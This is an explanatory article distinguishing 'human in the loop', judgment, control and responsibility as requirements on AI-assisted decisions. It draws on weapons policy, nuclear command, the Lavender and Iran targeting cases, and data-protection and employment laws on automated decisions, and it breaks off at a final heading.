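# Human responsibility, judgment, control and "in the loop" as requirements on automated decisions

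## Four ways of asking for a human in a machine-assisted decision

Armies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide which buildings to bomb, and banks use it to help decide which applicants to refuse. Government and company rules for such decisions commonly require a human somewhere in the process, and four phrases recur: a human "in the loop", human judgment, human control and human responsibility. These are different requirements, although officials and commentators often treat them as four names for one safeguard. An organisation can meet one of them while failing another.

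### A position, a way of thinking, a capacity, an answerable person

The United States has promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop using nuclear weapons, according to a May 2026 US report quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The phrase specifies the person's place in the process: they must act before the system's action takes effect. A looser arrangement puts the person "on the loop", where they watch the system act by itself and can step in to stop it.

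For weapons in general, the US Department of Defense instead uses the word "judgment". Its policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgment is a requirement on thinking, because a person must weigh the facts and values of a case and decide on that basis, whether seconds before the shot or days earlier, when planning the mission.

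Human control appears in OpenAI's contract to supply AI to the same department, which the current administration calls the Department of War. The clause printed in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Control is people's capacity to foresee, limit and stop what a system does, so that its effects follow their decisions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in defence and intelligence, has a narrower definition of "controllability", which covers the ability to monitor and correct a system but not to foresee what it will do.

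The fourth phrase, human responsibility, is prominent in Geneva, where a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The GGE's draft *Rolling text* (2025) states that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", and also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Responsibility means that an identifiable person or state must answer for the outcome. It differs from the other three requirements because a court or a government can assign it afterwards, to someone who never saw the target.

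A decision can easily meet one of the four requirements and fail another. A clerk who presses "approve" on every recommendation is in the loop but exercises no judgment. An officer may think hard before launching a missile that nobody can recall, but has no control over it after launch. A technician with a working stop switch has much of the control but may know nothing about the case. A state can pay compensation for a strike that no human approved, considered or could have stopped.

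People who work on these questions still treat the phrases as interchangeable. The Arms Control Association's factsheet, for example, describes the nuclear powers' promises as a "broad but loose consensus" for a human in the loop. Russia told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. China wrote in November 2025 that human beings must "take the ultimate responsibility" and that weapons must stay under human control. The consensus is indeed loose, because of Russia, China and the United States, only the United States tied a person to particular steps. A promise of ultimate responsibility alone would still allow a launch that nobody approved.

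A Defense Department official went further in a statement for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news article. According to the official, the department's position in Directive 3000.09 is that an operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous functions, and the operator and the chain of command answer for using any AI tool lawfully. That is a stricter rule than the one in the directive, whose policy sections and glossary don't contain the words "in the loop". Under the glossary's definition, an autonomous weapon system needs no operator after activation to choose its targets and attack them, and the policy sections set out how senior officials may approve such a weapon.

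According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), some of these expressions concern technical capacity and others military policy, but people often use them interchangeably. For example, Lin (2025), writing on nuclear command, prefers "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment" to plain "human control", treating a capacity and a way of thinking as alternatives. In December 2024, Russia opposed putting "meaningful human control" and similar terms into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

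### From detecting a target to striking it

Many of the rules concern weapons, and their wording turns on which step a machine performs. Soldiers call the sequence of steps the kill chain. Just Security reduces it to three: identify, track, engage. The glossary of Directive 3000.09 has a finer list, which runs roughly in this order:

1. Acquire: a sensor, such as a radar or a drone's camera, picks up an object.
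2. Track: the system follows the object as it moves.
3. Identify: a person or a program classifies it as, say, a tank or an ambulance.
4. Cue: the system brings the candidate to an operator's attention.
5. Select: a person or a program settles on this object, or this group of objects, as the thing to attack.
6. Prioritise and time: a person or a program puts the selected targets in order and picks the moment to fire.
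7. Guide: the munition steers itself, or an operator steers it, to the target.

For the Pentagon, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who selects its targets. If an operator selects the individual targets or the specific group, the department calls the weapon semi-autonomous, even if the weapon itself finds, follows and classifies objects, ranks the selected targets, times the shot and homes in. If software also selects the targets, the weapon is autonomous.

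Two cases from Just Security fall on either side of that line. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopter drones. Operators picked the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could correct their course after losing the radio link, identify and prioritise targets with onboard vision, and detonate on impact. Russia's V2U, a drone that loiters over an area before it attacks, can reportedly also select its targets, with no operator involved at any stage.

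Whether a weapon has a human "in the loop" or "on the loop" depends on how people choose to operate it as well as on its engineering. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", because the drone can run a whole mission while a person supervises. But Just Security reports that in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said the operator must still make the final call to engage or abort when the drone finds a potential target. This puts a human in the loop because of how the company and its customers chose to design and run the system. Under different procedures, much the same drone could fall into another category.

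Much military AI is decision support, meaning software that recommends or ranks options and leaves the formal decision to a person. In the sequence above, such software stops at cueing or is used again later to suggest an order of attack. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The same distinction applies outside war. Software that shows a loan officer a credit score is decision support, while a program that rejects the application without the officer makes the decision itself.

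Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. On a plain reading, it therefore does not cover a program that fills a screen with proposed targets, however heavily its users rely on it. This is a large gap, because AI models such as Anthropic's Claude can help troops identify likely targets. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign in Iran. Early in that war, US forces also struck a girls' school by mistake. The school was labeled a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. If an officer approved the strike because of that label, having a human in the loop did not prevent the error.

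The boundary between advice and weapon may also be moving. In September 2026 the Geneva group agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons as combinations of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari considers a network in which a sensor captures data, an analytical engine processes them and a weapon fires. Sari argues that the description, read literally, could cover the sensor and the engine merely because they can contribute to such an attack. States might then have to give both the legal review required for new weapons. It is unclear whether the delegates intended this.

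### Three rules from the law of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, binds attackers whatever technology they use. Three of its rules matter most for arguments about people and machines, and the Geneva draft lists all three as conditions for using an autonomous weapon. States wrote these rules down in 1977 in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts the core of the three rules as customary law.

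Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions in attack require planners to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that spare civilians as far as feasible, and to call off the attack if it turns out that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

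The rules of international humanitarian law (IHL) on distinction, proportionality and calling off attacks do not use the word "loop". Distinction is largely a question of fact, and software may well answer parts of it better than a tired analyst. Proportionality is harder to delegate to software because it requires weighing lives against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. The case for human judgment is strongest here. The duty to call off an attack can be met only if someone is still able to stop it, which is a matter of control. On responsibility, the Geneva draft states that IHL "imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines".

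### An invented targeting cell

An example with numbers makes the differences easier to see. The targeting cell that follows is invented, and so are its figures.

Software nominates 400 targets a day, and one of three reviewers must approve each strike before it goes ahead. One nomination in ten is wrong, for example because the supposed warehouse is a clinic or the unit that used the house left last week. Nothing on the screen marks these 40 errors. Each reviewer works ten hours a day, so together they have 3 × 10 × 60 = 1,800 minutes, or 4.5 minutes per target if they take no breaks and don't stop to discuss hard cases.

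If the software nominates 3,600 targets a day, with the same staff and error rate, the 1,800 minutes of review time allow 30 seconds per target, and 360 of the nominations are wrong. The commander would need 27 reviewers to restore the 4.5 minutes per target. Requiring two people to check every target as a safeguard would, with the original staff, leave each of them 15 seconds per target.

At the scale of the real campaign in Iran, three reviewers splitting 1,000 targets over a ten-hour shift would have 1.8 minutes for each. US forces presumably had far more than three people at work, so the comparison indicates the volume of targets but not how carefully anyone reviewed them.

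Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A reviewer who has just approved nine sound nominations from a machine will find it easy to approve the tenth, especially with only half a minute to look at it.

A human is as much in the loop at 3,600 nominations as at 400, because every strike still needs approval. The same commander is also still responsible for the strikes. But judgment has suffered, because probably no one can weigh expected civilian deaths against the military value of a building in 30 seconds, 1,200 times in a shift. Control depends on facts the figures don't include, such as whether the commander can restrict the area the software searches for targets, or abort a strike after approval.

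Suppose the reviewers of the original 400 nominations approve everything. The cell then hits the same targets it would have hit with no reviewers, including the 40 wrong ones, but every strike has a human approval on file. This is nominal compliance, which means meeting the wording of a requirement while the human makes no difference to the outcome. It can be hard to spot from outside, because the approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers rejected the right nominations. Perfect reviewers would approve 360 of the 400. Reviewers who rejected 40 at random would also approve 360, and on average 36 of those would be wrong.

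Three questions apply to each of the four phrases: what people and the system they use must do to meet the requirement, how an organisation could meet it in name only, and what evidence would show that it had failed.

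## A human in the loop

A human is in the loop when a decision can't take effect until a person acts. A quick test is what happens if the person does nothing. If a human is in the loop, the missile isn't fired and the loan application stays in the queue. A system that goes ahead unless a person objects in time has a human on the loop instead. A rule that requires a human in the loop sets no minimum for how long the person spends on a case, what they know about it, or how often they refuse.

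### From feedback loops to weapons

The phrase comes from control engineering, where the loop is a feedback loop. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with the desired value, and an actuator makes a correction, whose effect the sensor then measures. A thermostat does this without a person. A pilot flying by hand is part of the loop, reading the instruments, moving the stick and seeing the effect of each correction within moments. The person in a weapons loop usually acts only once, to let the system proceed, and may learn the result much later or never.

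Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, contains the standard division of weapons into those with a human in the loop, on the loop, or out of the loop. The report presented this division as already in use. Weapons with a human out of the loop are robots that select targets and deliver force without any human input.

The campaigners soon saw that the labels could mislead. In a briefing paper on US policy, Human Rights Watch (2013) also counted a weapon as "fully autonomous" if a human was technically on the loop but supervised it so little that they were effectively out of it. By the same reasoning, an operator who approves every target without reading the information about it is also out of the loop, even if the manual says they are in it.

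### The Pentagon's three categories

The US Department of Defense sorts weapons differently. The table sets its categories beside the loop terms, a match that Just Security calls rough.

| Human Rights Watch | Department of Defense | If the operator does nothing more after activation |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | The weapon attacks only targets or groups that an operator has selected |
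| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon selects and attacks targets, and the operator could have stopped it |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous | The weapon selects and attacks targets, and the operator may have no way to stop it |

The Pentagon classes operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, so a weapon called "autonomous" may or may not have a human supervising it. The semi-autonomous category, in the top row, is also broader than it looks. A semi-autonomous weapon may propose targets to an operator, who "selects" one by accepting the proposal. The category even includes missiles that lock on after launch, for which the Pentagon relies on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only what the operator chose. A missile may therefore find its target after the last human act and still count as semi-autonomous.

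The current version of the directive, from 2023, does not require a human in the loop. An autonomous weapon can go ahead if three senior officials approve it before formal development and three approve it again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these approvals in cases of urgent military need. Many people have believed that the directive does require a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch (2013), when it urged Washington to ban fully autonomous weapons, wrote that the original 2012 version did so "for now" for decisions about lethal force.

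The directive gives developers a reason to keep an operator in the loop, because a weapon meant to work only in semi-autonomous modes is exempt from the senior review. Just Security infers that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and notes that no reports contradict this. But senior officials could approve one under the existing policy.

The 2023 revision was supposed to clear up such misunderstandings. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, described it as "clarifications and refinements" in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). In June 2026 the White House gave the department 90 days to update the directive again. That put the deadline in early September, but no new version appears to be public. The order calls for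 AI systems that respect the chain of command and doesn't use the phrase "in the loop."

### What one approval covers

A rule that a human must approve every attack is incomplete until it names the unit of approval, meaning what one human decision covers.

Human approval is strictest when it covers a single target, as when an operator looks at one vehicle on a screen and approves an attack on it. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that loiters before it strikes, came close to this. According to Just Security, human operators largely piloted them and had to give up control only at the final dive.

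One approval can also cover a group. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla as a "specific target group", but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. An operator might therefore approve a dozen vehicles as targets without having examined each one.

A human's approval can also become outdated before the weapon acts on it. Just Security describes a scenario in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may then hunt for them one at a time. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 310 square kilometres. A tank that a drone finds there may belong to the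 approved formation or to a different one, and the drone may have no means of telling which.

By the loosest standard, a human is in the loop if someone activates the system. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and attacks enemy radars. It arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, since nobody picks the individual radar, but it has a human in the loop by this standard because someone decides to launch it. A landmine also meets the standard, because a soldier laid it.

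The person approving knows less about what the weapon will hit when they approve a group of targets instead of a single one, and less still when they approve only the weapon's activation. An army could move from the first to the last of these and describe its policy in the same words throughout. The directive partly addresses stale approvals by requiring a weapon to break off or get more input from the operator if it can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. This puts a person back in the loop, but only once the weapon reaches those limits, which the commander may have set generously.

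### Nuclear weapons

The important documents on nuclear weapons differ in their wording. The Nuclear Posture Review of 2022, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The United States repeated the core of that promise in May 2026. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. This is close in meaning to "in the loop", since it also requires a person to act. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

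The Biden–Xi statement was the first of its kind between the two countries, but it covers only the decision itself and doesn't name a step at which a person must act. The 2022 review also covers the actions that inform the president. For example, software might fuse satellite and radar data into a warning of incoming missiles, leaving the president a few minutes to respond. A president who orders a launch is in the loop, but that may not prevent a mistaken launch if the warning is false. Requiring a person to confirm the warning before it reaches the president is a separate safeguard, which the 2022 wording also covers.

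Congress may add a legal ban, which would be firmer than the review's promise. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This ban would be narrower than the promise because it leaves out AI that helps choose nuclear targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban that use. In mid-2026 it was still uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the committee's draft.

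### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known allegation of nominal compliance concerns Israel's war in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, reported that the army had used an AI system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. According to a summary by Longreads (2024), early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why it had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence.

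One source said officers often served only as a "rubber stamp". This source normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person Lavender had marked was male. Common Dreams quotes a source from the investigation, B., as saying that a human had to verify the target for "just a few seconds".

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the army disputed this account, saying that the computer's output was only advisory and that humans still made the key decisions. In a public statement at the time, the army also said that analysts must examine each target independently.

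Both sides could be right. If an officer had to authorise each bombing, there was a human in the loop, whether the officer took 20 seconds or an hour. The dispute is over what the officer contributed. At 20 seconds each, one officer could clear 180 targets an hour, and at the 10% error rate the magazine reported, 18 of them would be wrong. Checking the target's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian whose phone or name resembled a militant's, so the check could not have prevented most of the errors.

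If officers could adopt a whole list under a general order, much of the decision was made when a commander issued that order, and the approval applied more to the list than to each person on it.

The allegation rests on anonymous testimony, and the 20 seconds one officer reported may not be typical. But the sources were describing their own work, and the army's general statement about who decides doesn't contradict their account of how long it took. Figures on how many nominations officers rejected, and why, would be far better evidence than the testimony or the army's statement. Token review is also a problem in civil law, where a clerk may sign off an automated refusal without reading the file.

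### The pace of the Iran campaign

American officials also described people as making the decisions in the 2026 war with Iran. A few months into the war, the Pentagon told NOTUS that an operator had always been in the loop. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

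Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, reports in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. They struck 1,000 on the first day and averaged about 340 a day overall. The commentary *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) puts the total at 13,500 strikes and says the Maven Smart System supported almost all of them. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets.

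It is much less clear how closely people checked those targets. "Supported" could mean that Maven proposed a target or that it supplied some of the data. Cooper said that with AI, processes that once took hours or days took seconds, but a faster search for targets doesn't necessarily mean a faster review. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' time to review the intelligence was "exceedingly small" and that mistakes would follow. He gave no figure. The evidence that human approval was nominal is therefore weaker for Iran than for Gaza, where people who say they approved targets described how they did it.

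The strike on the girls' school in Minab, on the first day of the war, killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to O'Connor, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its own findings. A careful reviewer with more time might have stopped the strike if someone ignored a warning, but another approval would have achieved little if every reviewer saw the same outdated record.

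Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, doubts that the choice between human and machine is the main issue. In his experience, civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and AI that copies existing procedures can speed up that kind of error. He thinks checking the results after a strike matters more. Approval beforehand can't replace that check, but it doesn't prevent it.

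### Speed

The case for requiring a human in the loop is mostly practical. Soldiers, engineers and members of parliament can all understand the rule in the same way, provided it specifies what each approval covers. Engineers can build the weapon so that it cannot fire without an approval signal, and have the system record each approval for later investigation. If the operator can't respond, for example because the radio link is lost or they have fainted, the weapon doesn't fire. With a human on the loop, the weapon could still fire in these cases, because it only holds back if the supervisor objects.

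The rule is harder to observe from outside the organisation that applies it. According to Just Security, a 2021 UN report described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones, without a data link to an operator, against convoys and retreating forces in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes, which photographs of the drone can't confirm or refute.

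Critics object that modern war is too fast for this requirement, and for some kinds of defence they are clearly right. Suppose 20 missiles, each flying at 300 metres a second, appear 15 kilometres from a ship. The crew has 50 seconds before they arrive, or 2.5 seconds per missile if one person must approve each interception. Under that rule, the ship would probably be sunk. The Department of Defense therefore exempts some weapons from senior review when they defend bases or crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These weapons must target only objects, such as incoming missiles, and an operator must supervise them and be able to intervene.

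Armies don't necessarily need the same freedom when they attack. A warehouse or a headquarters building will usually still be there in an hour, although a mobile missile launcher may not be. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". A slower review would have delayed many strikes on the fixed sites on that list without losing the targets. Delay can still be harmful if the enemy uses the time to fire back or move equipment, but that risk varies by target and doesn't justify the same fast pace for all of them.

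AI can also save time without any change to the rule on strikes. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute. A warning to a pilot doesn't kill anyone, so a military can automate it and still require a person to approve each attack.

A harder objection is that people under time pressure approve things they shouldn't, so the requirement loses its value even when it is formally met. Automation bias makes this worse, but the problem is older than AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner on a human's order, killing all 290 people on board. Investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

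More staff would help with part of this. To give each of 1,000 targets half an hour of one person's attention in a day, a military would need 500 hours of work, or 50 people on ten-hour shifts, which is a small number for a campaign of this size. More staff would not be enough where a proper check requires a new satellite pass or a call to someone who knows the neighbourhood. A rule that only requires an approval does not oblige the commander to wait for either.

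## Human review of decisions about individuals

Lenders, employers and welfare offices can also have a person approve a decision that a computer has already made. The main European rule on such decisions began as a rule about having a human in the loop, and regulators and courts have added conditions to it ever since.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must also let the person obtain human intervention,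 give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" weakens Article 22. If an employee has to confirm each refusal before it goes out, the bank can argue that the decision is no longer solely automated, and that neither the ban nor the right to contest applies. On that reading, the bank could avoid Article 22 even if the employee confirmed every refusal without reviewing it.

European data protection authorities tried to close this gap in joint guidelines, which they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and a "token gesture" doesn't count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. These conditions require the reviewer to exercise judgment as well as take part in the process.

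### When the score is the decision

The guidelines assume that the software and its reviewer belong to the same organisation, but in a German case they belonged to different ones. SCHUFA, a private credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells this score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, the agency told her the score and outlined its method. It withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and said its customers made the actual decisions.

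If SCHUFA was right that only the lender had made a decision, OQ could not get an explanation from either of them, because the agency could explain the score but had made no decision, and the lender generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 in this way. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

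The judges treated the score itself as the legal decision because it largely settled the outcome. The decision was therefore still automated even if a loan officer reviewed OQ's file afterwards, however long the review took. This means the agency needs one of the three exceptions and has to give people meaningful information about the logic of the score.

The judgment sets no numerical threshold for "strongly", however. A bank that refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with low scores is surely covered, but one that refuses 70 may not be. The judgment also does not ban credit scoring, because a national law can authorise it with suitable safeguards. The German court that referred the case seriously doubted whether Germany's law did so.

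### Britain's "meaningful" involvement

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

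Parliament thus wrote the regulators' objection to token review into the statute, but also made automation easier. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A British lender can usually fully automate a refusal if it informs the applicant, lets them respond, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. For most decisions, the law now requires human review only after the decision, and only if the person affected asks for it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

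The act doesn't say what makes involvement meaningful. Ministers may define it later in secondary legislation, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for this. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, has set out its interpretation in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). According to a summary for employers from the legal publisher Chambers, the ICO expects a human to be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and to have the authority to change it. An impact assessment by the ICO (2026) reports "evidence of inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement", so organisations evidently interpret "meaningful" differently.

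### California's three elements

California has a more exact definition. Its privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025) quotes the test for involvement, under which the reviewer must:

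- know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A reviewer has to satisfy all three elements. A trainee who reads every file but can't overrule the software lacks authority. A manager with authority who looks only at the score fails the second element if the file holds other relevant information. A reviewer whose employer has told them to follow the score fails the third.

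The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. That part covers decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or health care. A business that uses the technology for such a decision must notify people beforehand, give them access to information about how the technology works, and generally let them opt out. Instead of an opt-out, it can offer an appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. None of these requirements apply if the business's reviewers meet the three-part test from the start, because the technology then falls outside the definition.

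This gives businesses a reason to claim human involvement, and critics expected them to do so with little effort. The California Privacy Protection Agency's first draft, *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision. The employers' association SHRM quotes the draft's example, a score that a reviewer uses as "a primary factor" in a significant decision. That provision would have covered much the same arrangement as the SCHUFA judgment. The agency dropped it in May 2025 to simplify matters for businesses, and the campaign group Consumer Watchdog objected that the opt-out now seemed to cover only decisions that fully replace a person's judgment.

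Other critics told the California Privacy Protection Agency that companies had already used minimal human involvement to get around New York City's law on hiring software. Some asked it to require that reviewers have enough time and resources as well as authority. The agency declined in *FSOR Appendix B*, which contains its replies to comments, saying that the duty to analyse the output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". Business groups worried that nobody could review every piece of relevant information, and the agency assured them that reviewers needn't look at all of it.

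The agency's reply about review time is helpful because a lawyer could cite it against a company whose reviewers spend two seconds on a case. But the reply sets no minimum time, and it appears in a 141-page table of responses, not in the definition. The agency also removed some paperwork requirements that would have made token review easier to detect. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, it deleted language on evaluating the need for human involvement from the required risk assessments and no longer requires businesses to document certain policies and training for automated decisions.

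Colorado's law, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a lower threshold. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that it covers technology that makes, guides or assists an important decision if the output "materially influences" the result. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. A lender therefore can't avoid the law just by adding a competent reviewer. If an automated score still materially influences the decision, the lender must disclose its use and, after an adverse decision, explain its role.

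### Checking a dismissal

California has also passed SB 947, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act", which bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline workers. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, say no other US state has such a ban. An employer that relies primarily on an automated system for these decisions must have a human "corroborate" its output. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027.

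Requiring a reviewer to corroborate an output is stricter than requiring approval, because the reviewer needs grounds for agreeing. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), which described the bill in early September, an employer may not act on an output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The dismissal therefore can't go ahead if the reviewer does nothing.

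Lawyers and consultants differ over what the reviewer may consult. Under CDF's account, the reviewer may use either the data that produced the output or other supporting information, such as personnel files and witness interviews. Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026) describes a check that must use information from outside the system. If a warehouse scanner wrongly records that a worker was idle for three hours, a reviewer who consults only the scanner data will confirm the error, but asking the shift supervisor may reveal that the scanner was broken.

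### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 approaches the problem from the design of the system. Article 14 requires developers to build "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The category includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
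- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Most of this concerns what a person *can* do. The first three abilities are preconditions for judgment, and the last two concern control. Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to approve each decision, so a system that automatically rejects job applicants while a supervisor watches could comply with it, although Article 22 of the GDPR might still forbid the rejections. Article 14 makes an exception for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border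 authorities.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

The table compares what follows under each law if no qualifying human takes part.

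| Law | If no qualifying human takes part |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation may not make the decision unless an exception applies |
| UK data law | The organisation may usually make the decision, with safeguards |
| California privacy rules | The business owes notice, access and usually an opt-out or appeal |
| California SB 947 | The employer may not discipline or dismiss on the system's output |
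| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The developer or the user of the system breaches its own duty |

### 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-documented civilian case of nominal review involves fairly simple software used by Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. The news organisation ProPublica investigated it in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published in March 2023. In many states, a doctor must review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, PxDx, checked whether the test or procedure was on the company's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the system passed the claim to a company doctor, who could sign off denials in batches.

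Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to ProPublica. That comes to about 100 hours of work. At five minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that denying 50 claims at a time took ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx sped up payment for routine procedures, that the software was not AI, and that patients lost no care because the review came after treatment. The last point is true, but a patient whose claim is denied may have to pay the bill. Most of the denials may also have been correct, since checking a diagnosis code against a list may need little medical skill, but in that case the doctors' signatures only served to comply with the rule.

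Appeals would have left many of the mistakes uncorrected. ProPublica reported that when Cigna considered adding one test to the system, the company expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a denial. At that rate, 950 of every 1,000 wrong denials would stand even if reviewers decided every appeal correctly. Any law that provides human review only on request likewise leaves errors in place when people don't ask for it.

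### What AI companies require of their customers

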